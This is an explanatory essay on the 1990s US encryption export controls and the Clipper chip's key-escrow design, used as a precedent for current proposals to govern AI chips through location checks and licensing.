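# The 1990s crypto wars and the Clipper chip as a precedent for AI chip governance

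## Background: encryption, AI chips and why the two are compared

The crypto wars were a dispute, from about 1991 to 2000, over United States government limits on strong encryption, which even a well-funded intelligence agency cannot readily break. ("Crypto" here means cryptography, not cryptocurrency.) The government required licences for exports of encryption products. It also promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but left federal agencies with a copy of each chip's key. By 2000 it had abandoned nearly all of these policies. The government now licenses exports of the chips that train large AI models, and Congress is considering whether to make manufacturers build in a way to check where those chips are. Opponents of such controls, including the chip maker Nvidia and many people in the cryptocurrency world, cite the Clipper chip as proof that the idea has already failed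 once.

### Encryption and export control

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, the key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is like sending papers in a steel box with a combination padlock. The papers are the message, locking the box is encryption, and the combination is the key. A thief who steals the box can try every combination in turn. Four dials of ten digits give 10,000 combinations, which a thief could try in an afternoon. A fifth dial raises the number of combinations to 100,000.

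Key length works in much the same way, except that computers count in bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The cipher that the US government adopted as its standard in the 1970s has a 56-bit key, with about 72 quadrillion possible values. A computer that tested a billion keys a second would need a little over two years to try them all. The same computer would need about eighteen minutes for 40-bit keys and about ten thousand billion billion years for 128-bit keys. A rule that caps key length therefore determines who has enough computing power to search for the key.

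Encryption with a single shared key requires both people to agree on the key beforehand. In 1976, the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution, public-key cryptography, which uses two linked keys. Anyone may have the public key and use it to lock a message, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. This let strangers write to each other in secret. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) explains that until then, almost no one except governments, armies and intelligence agencies had modern encryption.

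An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information can leave the country or reach foreigners. Sales at home remain legal. The controls can apply to more than physical shipments. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warned the engineering society IEEE that a symposium on cryptography would break the arms-export rules. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study of earlier technologies by a RAND researcher, describes the episode (Vermeer, 2024). Until 1996 the United States classed encryption products as munitions and limited the key length of those sold abroad.

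### The crypto wars in brief

Strong encryption reached the general public in 1991, when the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. The US government kept limiting exports through licensing, so many American companies sold weakened versions of their products abroad or stayed out of foreign markets. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which relied on key escrow, in which a third party stores keys so that the government can obtain them with legal authority. Privacy groups, cryptographers and most of the computer industry opposed it, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could bypass the government's access. Officials then turned to escrow in software and offered to let exporters use longer keys if they adopted it, but that failed too. Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein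 and others argued in court that source code is speech, and in September 1999 the White House lifted virtually all limits on exports of retail encryption products, whatever their key length.

### AI chips as a place to apply rules

An AI chip is a processor designed for training and running large AI models, mostly in data centres. Training means using a vast amount of data to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that thousands of chips must share the work.

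*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual case for governing AI through these chips. Data and algorithms can be copied freely across borders, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one owner can have at a time. The largest developers also need a great many chips. The computation used in the biggest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year for a decade, and by 2025 a leading developer might use over 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its systems. Very few companies are central to the supply. Nvidia dominates design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC does the manufacturing, and the Dutch firm ASML makes machines that the manufacturing depends on. High-end AI chips for data centres also made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule could target them without affecting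 phones.

This reasoning is strongest for training the largest models. Once training ends, the result is a file of weights, which people can copy as easily as they copied PGP. Running the model still requires chips, but running one copy takes far fewer than training did.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules define a restricted chip by its performance, much as the older rules defined restricted encryption by its key length. Their scope keeps growing. In November 2026, the United States limited China's access to data centres in other countries, according to Chris Miller's *The chip war's next battleground* (The Straits Times, 2026). Their weak point is enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the controls, including that officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale and can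 detect shipments diverted through third countries. The controls provide no means of doing either, and smugglers have exploited this gap.

This explains the interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip, its firmware (the built-in software that operates it) or its enclosure that verify or limit where or how someone uses the chip. One example is location verification, which checks that a chip is in or near the place where it is allowed to be. The Chip Security Act would require it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the Act among three bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence legislation. Other proposals would go further by limiting how many chips an owner can link together, or by making a chip's operation depend on a licence.

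*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sets out an early design for the licensing version. A protected module on the chip checks for a valid licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If the licence lapses, the module blocks the chip from working. Much of the technology already exists in commercial products. Apple uses on-chip features to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and some online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. But those features do not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and CNAS estimated that adequate protection would take leading firms eighteen months to four years of work.

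CNAS also maintained that none of this requires secret monitoring or back doors (hidden ways in). Later that year, CNAS (2024) added that without export controls, keeping advanced AI from malicious users could require intrusive surveillance that would harm American competitiveness and democratic values. Critics are unpersuaded, and the comparison with Clipper is understandable because in both cases a device's owner has to accept hardware that serves somebody else's purposes. But Clipper gave the government a way to access the content of conversations, whereas a location check reveals where a chip is and a licence gives an outsider the power to stop it from working.

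### The decentralists

Many of the people who make the comparison most forcefully belong to the cryptocurrency, privacy and open-source communities and believe that no single body should control a general-purpose technology. They can be called "decentralists", though they have no common organisation and disagree on many other issues.

Their lineage goes back to the cypherpunks. In 1992 Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, and Eric Hughes began gathering cryptographers, engineers and hackers in the San Francisco Bay Area to discuss how encryption could defeat state surveillance. Jude Milhon, a member of the group, coined the name from "cipher" and "cyberpunk". Most of the activity soon moved to an email list, which had nearly a thousand members according to *Cypherpunk* (Ramiro and de Queiroz, 2022) and close to 2,000 at its late-1990s peak according to *Sinking the Clipper Chip* (Discourse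 Magazine, 2025). May's views were close to anarchism, but the list included both socialists and anarcho-capitalists, who agreed in opposing limits on encryption.

They also shared a strategy, which Hughes (1993) summarized in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* as "Cypherpunks write code." He argued that governments and corporations gain from knowing about people, so nobody should expect them to grant privacy out of kindness. People who want privacy have to build the tools for it and give them away. The plan depends on his claims that nobody can destroy software or shut down a widely dispersed system, and that a law against cryptography stops at the border of the country that passed it. Zimmermann had acted on similar reasoning two years earlier. Alarmed by a Senate bill that proposed government access to private communications, he released PGP for free so that strong encryption would spread too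 widely for anyone to recall.

The manifesto is dated 9 March 1993, five weeks before the White House announced Clipper. The cypherpunks had just written that the state would never willingly let them have privacy, and now it was offering them privacy while keeping a spare key for itself. They planned a boycott of AT&T, which had agreed to put the chip in its new secure telephone. In August 1994 they held a two-hour panel on Clipper at a hackers' conference in New York, where one speaker displayed the chip on a raised middle finger. Two years later the proposal was dead. The movement has not forgotten that it took on the NSA in its first years and ended up on the winning side.

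The cypherpunks get somewhat more credit for Clipper's defeat than they deserve. Apple, IBM, Microsoft and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed it, and industry had a kind of influence in Washington that a mailing list lacked. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a historical study from Royal Holloway, concludes that key escrow failed because industry warned that it would hold back American technology companies abroad. The study presents this as an answer to a previously unsettled question.

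Cypherpunk ideas nonetheless carried over into later technology, including the anonymity network Tor, launched in 2002, and Bitcoin, which dates from 2008. Some of today's leading figures openly embrace them. Lorepunk (2023), in *Vitalik Buterin Wants To “Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again”*, reported on an essay in which Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, urged his community to return to its early ideals. These include decentralisation, open participation and resistance to censorship, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin proposes reviving the ‘cypherpunk’ ethos in Ethereum*. Juan Benet, who created the file-sharing system IPFS, looks back to the first cypherpunks and the crypto wars in his talk *How to be cypherpunk*, and counts himself as a cypherpunk.

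The comparison with encryption reached AI through open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. *America Should Out-Open China*, a 2026 newsletter from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, treats open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency as part of one dispute over whether lawful technology may exist "without a government-accessible chokepoint". It argues from the Clipper case that criminals and hostile states would never have chosen encryption the government could open, so the restriction would have weakened only those who obeyed it.

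Others want to remove the chokepoint through engineering. In June 2026, after a shutdown of Anthropic's AI model Fable, The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* reported that Polosukhin, of the blockchain project NEAR, plans to run models across an open network of machines so that no single party can switch them off. Brukhman, the founder of the investment firm CoinFund, says the world has enough ordinary graphics chips to compete with the leading laboratories if developers can train models across scattered machines. crypto.news' *CoinFund founder says Anthropic order proves AI control risk* lists seven teams that he cites as working on this and notes that technical limits remain. If he is right, rules on AI chips would be weaker, because much of their force comes from the need to gather so many chips. NEAR's approach relies on secure enclaves, protected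 areas of a chip that can show which code ran without exposing the data. CNAS wants to use the same kind of feature for verification.

### Two ways to use a precedent

People who cite Clipper against AI chip controls may mean that the mechanism is inherently flawed and would fail wherever it was tried. They may instead mean only that it failed under the conditions of the 1990s, which leaves open whether it would fail under different ones.

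Nvidia took a stronger line in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which called Clipper a "debacle" and argued that any built-in way to disable a chip gives attackers a single point of failure to exploit. Nvidia sells chips and so has a commercial interest, but whether its argument holds depends on the mechanism rather than on Nvidia's motives. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill expressly rules out back doors and kill switches.

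Some of the original objections to Clipper applied to key escrow in general, while others depended on the circumstances of the time. Kehl and colleagues record a clear example of each. Diffie objected that escrow brought back reliance on a third party to protect the keys, which public-key cryptography had made unnecessary. That objection applies to any escrow scheme, whenever it is built and however well it is engineered. Senator Patrick Leahy asked why a sophisticated criminal would use the one code to which the government held the keys, when many others were on the market. His objection would lose most of its force if there were no alternatives. Blaze's discovery is harder to classify. He found a fault in one design, which a better design might have avoided, so it counts against escrow in general only if such systems tend to have faults of that sort.

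Vermeer calls encryption a cautionary tale. He attributes the failure to govern it to a lost consensus between government and industry and to the difficulty of controlling things that are not physical. He contrasts it with nuclear technology, which had high barriers to entry and many physical assets that a government could control, while encryption had low barriers and no such assets. He does not put AI in either category. Rules that depend on containing software or model weights look to him like a repeat of the 1990s. Rules on hardware look more promising, though he warns that they too could fail if general-purpose computers become enough to build dangerous models.

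Building a control into hardware doesn't guarantee that it will work. Clipper was a physical chip from a single supplier, but that did little to help the government while anyone who disliked it could use other encryption. Similarly, the effectiveness of a limit built into an AI chip depends on whether buyers who refuse it can find comparable computing power elsewhere.

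## How the United States licensed encryption exports

Until the end of 1996, a company that wanted to sell encryption abroad usually had to apply to the office that licensed weapons exports. The Arms Export Control Act gave the State Department authority over munitions, and the department's rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), included the US Munitions List. That list covered most hardware and software that could keep information secret. The Commerce Department ran a separate, more lenient list, the Commerce Control List, for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

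The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study for the Defense Department, is the fullest contemporary account of the system. After talking to senior officials, the Council's committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, since intelligence officials accepted that they could not prevent it forever. The controls also let the government see and influence what companies were building before the products reached the world market.

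### From request to licence

A company that did not know which list covered its product could ask the State Department to classify it by filing a "commodity jurisdiction" request. The NSA judged how the export would affect national security, and the State Department issued the decision. If the product went onto the Commerce list, the company could generally sell it abroad after a single government review, without asking again. Often this applied only to the object code, the ready-to-run form of a program. The source code, which programmers write and can easily change, usually stayed on the Munitions List.

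Exporting a product on the Munitions List required a licence that named the foreign recipient and the permitted uses. The exporter had to write those limits into its contract with the buyer. Until September 1994, almost every encryption export needed its own licence. After that, one approval could cover repeated shipments to customers in approved countries.

The State Department had no deadline and could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest. Its reasons were sometimes classified, and then the applicant never learned them. No court could review the decision. Under the Commerce list, officials had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds for refusal and had to consider whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere.

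NSA approval did not guarantee a licence. The National Research Council heard about an American bank that wanted encryption for its branch in China. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, as it might have done with a shipment of arms, and the contract went to a Swiss firm.

There were exceptions. Products for banking and money transactions could use keys of any length, and products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering with data went directly onto the Commerce list. Officials also usually let American-controlled companies use strong encryption in their foreign offices, but they never wrote this practice into the rules. One company's government contacts had promised it automatic approval, but it was still waiting after more than a year.

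Officials and companies described the process to the committee very differently. National security officials said they approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Companies said the real negotiation took place beforehand, in informal talks with the NSA about what they would have to change, and that they did not bother to apply when those talks went badly. Both accounts can be true, in which case the approval rate is a poor measure of how many products the system kept off the market. Some companies would criticise the process only in confidence, because they feared how officials would treat their next application.

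### Why posting code was an export and printing it was not

Mailing a disk of encryption software abroad was plainly an export, but the rules were much less clear when someone in California put the same software on a public server and someone in France copied it. The committee found no formal document that settled whether the upload or the download was the export. In a March 1994 letter, the State Department suggested to one lawyer that posting was acceptable if the server admitted only users in the United States and Canada. Otherwise, the file could be kept in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, with a notice restricting it to those two countries. The letter gave no assurance to anyone else.

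A server open to the whole world was treated as delivering copies to the whole world, and new rules in December 1996 made this explicit. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* grew out of Daniel Bernstein's request for a licence. In that case, Judge Fletcher (1999) wrote that "export" now included making encryption software available online to people outside the country, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers abroad.

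In 1994 the State Department treated encryption code printed in a book differently from the same code on a disk. The engineer Philip Karn had asked whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained working source code for several ciphers. On 2 March the department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction but that this did not cover the accompanying disks, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). A week later Karn submitted a disk containing the code printed in the book. In October the U.S. Department of State (1994) confirmed on appeal that the disk was a "defense article".

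Officials treated the book as published information and the disk as a working product. Cryptographers found this absurd, and one circulating comment was "They think that terrorists can't type?" The National Research Council partly defended the distinction. It argued that print is a small obstacle, since someone has to type in the code and may make mistakes, and that a policy of denial works by accumulating obstacles. Permission to export the disk would also have made it hard to refuse other software. Still, the committee admitted that controls pushed this far looked "manifestly ridiculous". When the government rewrote the rules in 1996, it kept the exemption for print but, as Fletcher noted, reserved the right to restrict printed code that a scanner could easily read.

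### The 40-bit arrangement

Case-by-case licensing suited specialised equipment for banks and governments better than mass-market software, because a company could not seek approval for every foreign customer who bought a word processor. In the early 1990s, Representative Mel Levine of California introduced a bill to allow exports of any commercially available encryption program, and the NSA agreed to a compromise. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) dates the agreement between the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association to 17 July 1992.

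Under this agreement, mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if they used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. The programs also had to prevent users from altering the encryption or replacing it with a stronger kind. Approval was close to automatic. The State Department sent the program's maker a key and test data, the maker encrypted the data with its product, and the product qualified if the result was correct.

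The committee could find no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA would approve only what it could easily break. The committee pointed out that anyone who reasons this way will distrust every key length the government accepts, making agreement impossible. But there were grounds for suspicion. Garfinkel reported at the time in *NSA allows encryption* that one fast computer could break a 40-bit key in a year. An executive at the computer maker NeXT said that a few hundred of its workstations could do it in a day.

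The limit weakened the encryption that many Americans used. In the United States and Canada, Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser that supported 128-bit keys. It also offered a free version online, which it limited to 40 bits because people abroad could download it. Americans were allowed to have the strong version, but downloading was so much easier that the weak one became far more common, even in the United States. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not.

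American information technology companies made about half of their sales abroad. Writing separate domestic and export versions of a program was relatively cheap, but marketing and supporting both was expensive, so many companies sold a single version with encryption weak enough to pass export review. The FBI told the committee that export controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption within the United States, where no law restricted its sale. The effects also outlasted the policy. Vermeer connects weak "export-grade" options in technical standards to security flaws that were still coming to light in 2023, including some in a radio system for emergency services.

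### How long a 40-bit key lasts

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. The table shows how long it would take to try them all at 90 billion keys a second, roughly the speed of the machine that cracked the government's 56-bit standard in 1998.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion (1.1 × 10¹²) | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion (7.2 × 10¹⁶) | 9 days and 6 hours |
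| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 426,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average, a search finds the key after trying half of the possible keys. Going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a search that takes seconds at 40 bits takes days at 56.

No one outside government was known to have such a machine in 1992, but within a few years people were breaking 40-bit keys with ordinary equipment. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to break a message sent to Netscape's online order form, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same, also in eight days, with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

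Better equipment was already on sale. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, calculated that a $400 card with a programmable chip would find a 40-bit key in about five hours. If the card ran constantly for three years, each key would cost eight cents. A company that spent $300,000 on custom chips could find a 40-bit key in under a fifth of a second and a 56-bit key in three hours.

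They also worked out how quickly a key of a given length becomes easier to find. Moore's law, a rule of thumb, holds that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. Each doubling cancels one bit of key length. In 1996, $10,000 worth of programmable chips would have needed about a year and a half to find a 56-bit key. Ten years later, after between six and seven doublings, chips bought for the same sum would search about a hundred times faster and find the key in less than a week.

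Users of encryption can easily stay ahead of people trying to read their messages, because encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 75 bits for protection at the time and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for twenty years. The export limit stopped users from switching to longer keys, while the people trying to read their messages got faster machines every year. A 40-bit limit might have been a tolerable compromise while only an intelligence agency could search the keys, but by 1996 a student could do it too, which undermined the rationale for the limit. Officials have to keep revising any fixed technical threshold, including the performance limits on AI chips.

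### Zimmermann and PGP

Zimmermann's free program PGP never went through this licensing process. His lawyer later said that Zimmermann "gave it to friends" as a political statement, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. In June 1991 someone posted the program to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. Zimmermann always maintained that he did not post it. He told people not to download or use PGP outside the United States, but foreigners could easily copy it. It became one of the most widely used systems for encrypting email.

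In 1993 it emerged that Zimmermann was the target of a criminal investigation into possible violations of the export laws. The National Research Council thought officials were really worried about the number of people using PGP, because two copies of a good encryption program abroad would do no harm to American intelligence, but 20 million might. The regulations didn't distinguish between programs by their number of users, so the government could only rely on the broad ban on unlicensed exports.

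The case also showed a limit on the government's leverage. Officials could bargain with a software company because it needed approval for its next product and had foreign sales to lose, but they had nothing comparable to offer or withhold when someone gave a program away.

The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, though it could not say by how much, because few people in the United States used encryption either. A survey by the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but the committee found serious flaws in several foreign ones, such as a British product that accepted a one-character key. Large companies were reluctant to rely on free software with no established vendor. Most people would use encryption only if it came built into programs they already had, and American companies made most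 of those programs. But the major powers, which were among the most important intelligence targets, designed their own encryption.

On 11 January 1996, federal prosecutors in northern California closed the investigation and said that they would not charge anyone over the 1991 posting. They gave no reason. In *News Release* (1996), Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, suggested that his client might not have broken the law. He also thought the government might have feared losing in court, since a judge could have ruled that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. This is speculation by defence counsel, but it fits the State Department's failure to say clearly what counted as an export online. Dubois warned that exporting encryption was still illegal, and IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported that prosecutors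 also cautioned against reading the decision as a change of policy.

### Executive Order 13026

The policy changed ten months later, at least on paper, when President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 on 15 November 1996. The order provided for moving all encryption products except those designed for military use from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. The White House (1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect privacy outside the military and the importance of the market to the American economy. The Commerce Department published its rules in the Federal Register (1996) on 30 December.

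*Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) denied encryption several of the advantages that a move to the Commerce list would have brought an ordinary product. Officials could still consider whether foreign companies sold comparable products, but they no longer had to. Clinton declared that exports could harm national security even where such products existed, and that the facts were too sensitive for courts to examine. He also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on the committees that reviewed encryption exports.

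The new rules still required a licence for every destination except Canada, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997). Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. Encryption software needed a licence even if it was publicly available, although other publicly available software was usually exempt.

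Exporters did gain in two ways. Commerce had to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the President, although the President had no deadline. Some products could also avoid individual licensing after a single review. These included mass-market software, and products with 56-bit keys if the company promised to develop a way for someone other than the user to recover the key.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the changes did "little to change the underlying regulations on encryption" (CDT 1996). The objection was largely right about the licensing rules. The White House had also kept the option of returning encryption to the Munitions List if the Commerce controls proved inadequate.

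## How the Clipper chip and its key escrow worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone scrambler, the TSD-3600D, that it could sell within the United States without an export licence. The device plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's 56-bit cipher. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the NSA hurriedly drew up plans for an encryption system that the government could decrypt, and AT&T agreed to use that system in its product instead. The company recalled the original model, which soon disappeared from the market.

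### The proposal of 16 April 1993

The new system became public in April 1993 as the Clipper chip. According to the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), businesses and private citizens needed better protection for their calls than the existing federal standard gave them, but encryption that strong would also make lawful wiretaps useless. Key escrow was meant to protect calls while keeping lawful wiretaps possible. President Clinton directed the Attorney General to arrange for someone to hold the keys and to ask manufacturers of encryption hardware to install the chip.

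Officials correctly stressed that Clipper gave the police no new legal powers. A tap would need the same authorisation as before. The chip was meant to keep taps useful once people began to encrypt their calls.

The technical rules followed in February 1994, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards for federal computer systems, published FIPS 185, the *Escrowed Encryption Standard*. The standard names the secret parts of the design without describing them. Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid gave a much fuller account that September in *Key Escrowing Today*. Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST, and Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one of five outside experts who had reviewed the technology. Their article is a good guide to how the system was supposed to run. They expected the safeguards to make the risk of unauthorised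 access negligible, but said they were not assessing how well those safeguards would work.

### The keys and the access field

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and classified. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than DES's, so it had about 17 million times as many possible keys. The cipher was older than the dispute with AT&T, since the standard cites an NSA report on it from May 1991.

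The government kept Skipjack secret because anyone could have used a public design to build a device with the government's strong cipher but without the escrow. The standard required tamper-resistant hardware for the same reason. The company Mykotronx designed the chip and, after manufacture, permanently programmed it with an identifier and two keys. The table lists these along with the two values that changed from call to call.

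| Value | Length | Where it was kept | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call key | 80 bits | In the two telephone devices, during a call | Encrypts the conversation |
| Device key | 80 bits | In one chip, and in two parts with two agencies | Encrypts the government's copy of the call key |
| Family key | 80 bits | In every compatible chip, and in police decryption computers | Encrypts the whole access field |
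| Identifier | 32 bits | In one chip | Shows which device key to ask for |
| Check value | 16 bits | Computed by the chip | Lets the receiving chip reject a false access field |

The device key never encrypted any speech. Its only purpose was to lock a copy of the call key for the government. The chip sent that copy in a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). If E(*k*, *x*) means "*x* encrypted with key *k*", the contents were roughly:

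LEAF = E(family key, [E(device key, call key), identifier, check value])

The 128-bit LEAF contained the encrypted call key (80 bits), the identifier (32 bits) and the check value (16 bits). Decrypting the LEAF with the family key revealed the identifier, but the call key inside was still encrypted. Only the device key could decrypt it. The receiving telephone did not need this copy of the call key, because the two devices had already agreed on the key. But its chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a LEAF that passed the check. This rule was meant to stop people from using Skipjack while withholding the government's copy of the key.

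Two agencies each held one part of the device key, and neither part alone revealed anything about the key. The programming computer generated the first part at random. It made the second by comparing the first with the device key bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. For example, if a four-bit key is 1011 and the first part is 0110, the second part is 1101. Comparing the two parts in the same way recovers the key, 1011. Someone who has only 0110 can't rule out any of the sixteen possible keys, because each one corresponds to a different second part.

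This is much safer than cutting the key in half. An agency holding 40 of the 80 bits would have only the other 40 left to search, no more than for an export-grade key. The designers also encrypted both parts under another key, which could be rebuilt only with a number from each agency, so neither agency alone could read even its own part.

The programming took place in a secure room of the kind used for intelligence work, with officers from both agencies present. If one of them had to leave, everyone left and the officers double-locked the door. When the programming was done, the officers carried the parts away on floppy disks in tamper-detecting packages and stored them in safes that took two people to open.

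In April 1993 the White House promised that two independent entities would hold the keys. Its *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named them as NIST and a division of the Treasury Department. Both belong to the executive branch, so the split protected people against a dishonest clerk or a burglary at one site much better than against an administration that wanted the keys. The Justice Department sponsored the system, wrote the rules for releasing keys and audited compliance with them. The FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, was to be the first user.

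### A wiretap from start to finish

Suppose a court has authorised the police to tap the telephone of Ray, a suspected smuggler. He is about to call his supplier, Joan, and both have Clipper devices. The tap would follow the procedures that Denning and Smid describe for mid-1994.

1. Ray and Joan each press a button on their devices. The devices agree on a fresh 80-bit call key by exchanging only public values, so the key itself does not cross the line in the open.
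2. Each chip sends the other a LEAF. Once both have passed the check, the chips encrypt the conversation in both directions with the same call key.
3. The telephone company routes the tapped line to a police monitoring site, where officers record the call. It sounds like noise, so they pass it through a Key Escrow Decrypt Processor, a personal computer with a special circuit board that starts only when someone inserts a physical key.
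4. The processor already has the family key. It opens the outer layer of each LEAF and displays the identifiers of the two chips.
5. The police send both agencies a certificate giving the identifier of Ray's chip, the legal authority for the tap, its duration and the serial number of the processor. A government attorney confirms that the tap is lawful.
6. At each agency, two officers open the safe and copy the relevant part of Ray's device key onto a disk. They carry it to the monitoring site by hand and check the processor's serial number before loading the disk.
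7. The processor combines the parts into the device key, uses it to unlock the call key, and uses the call key to decrypt what Ray and Joan said. It can do the same with any earlier calls recorded under the tap, and officers can follow later ones almost live.
8. When the court order runs out, an officer erases the device key and the agencies receive confirmation. If none arrives, they tell the Justice Department, which investigates.

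The designers wanted to automate most of this so that police could be listening within two hours of presenting their certificates. When Denning and Smid wrote, the agencies had not yet released a key for a real investigation.

In step 4, the officers identify the devices on the line with the family key alone, before either agency has done anything. They need the agencies' consent to decrypt the call itself.

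The court order covers a fixed period, but the device key that the police obtain in step 7 never changes. It opens any recorded call that Ray's device has made or will make. It also opens Joan's side of those calls, because both sides use one call key. Only procedural rules protected calls outside the order. The police had to use the processor named in the certificate, and the officer had to erase the key on time. If a copy of the device key leaked, Ray could protect his future calls only by buying a new device, and he could not protect calls that had already been recorded.

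### Terms of use

The Clipper standard was voluntary for companies and private citizens, and even federal agencies could choose other encryption. It covered unclassified voice, fax and computer data sent over ordinary telephone lines.

The government tried to make the chip attractive by buying it. The Justice Department planned to purchase several thousand devices with money from a fund of seized assets, which Blaze describes as AT&T's reward for cooperating. Under FIPS 185, other agencies could order escrowed equipment without the formal waiver from the DES standard that they would otherwise have needed.

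The government also used easier exports as an inducement. Companies could sell Clipper products in most countries after an initial review, while most strong encryption remained subject to export licensing. Blaze calls this a carrot alongside the stick of arms control. Foreign buyers had less reason to want Clipper products, since the American government would hold the keys.

Many people doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary. In April 1993, officials declined to say whether they would restrict other encryption if Clipper failed. They called it a question for their policy review and said they did not regard unbreakable commercial encryption as every American's right. By February 1994, the White House was saying that Americans could buy and use any encryption they liked, and that it did not intend to change this.

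### The public comments

NIST (1993) announced the draft standard on 29 July and took comments until 28 September. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports 320 responses, of which 22 came from government bodies, 22 from industry organisations and 276 from individuals. Nearly all the individuals and industry organisations opposed the standard.

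| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the escrow system were missing | 19 | 213 |
| The cipher was secret | 15 | 193 |
| The system might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| A standard was premature before the policy review ended | 8 | 181 |
| American companies would become less competitive | 8 | 28 |
| It might lead to a ban on other encryption | 5 | 200 |
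| Criminals were unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had gathered 225 of the comments by email and passed them on, and most of the responses repeated its points. Far fewer individuals raised the objections about competitiveness and criminals, which were not on its list. The figures for individuals are therefore evidence of a well-organised campaign rather than of two hundred separate assessments of the design. The industry column is better evidence. Nineteen of the 22 organisations thought NIST had left out too much for anyone to judge the system, and seven federal bodies agreed. A member of NIST's own advisory board called the notice "content-free".

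NIST answered that the choice of escrow agencies and the handling of keys were matters for the Attorney General and outside the scope of a technical standard. It defended keeping Skipjack secret as essential to escrow. Its reply about criminals was weaker: it said only that the administration wanted escrowed devices to be widespread and affordable, which does not explain why criminals would buy them.

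NIST did make some technical changes. It changed the standard to require that the device key have two parts, each generated and stored independently. After one commenter pointed out that the police should be able to hear both sides of a conversation, it also required both directions to use the same call key. This made eavesdropping easier, because with separate keys officers would have needed a second court order to hear the other party.

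NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The Commerce Secretary approved the standard, and it took effect on 11 March 1994.

### A secret design in fixed hardware

In April 1994 Blaze wrote a paper showing that the chip could not reliably enforce key escrow. A user could encrypt messages with the chip's strong cipher and keep the government from decrypting them with the escrowed key.

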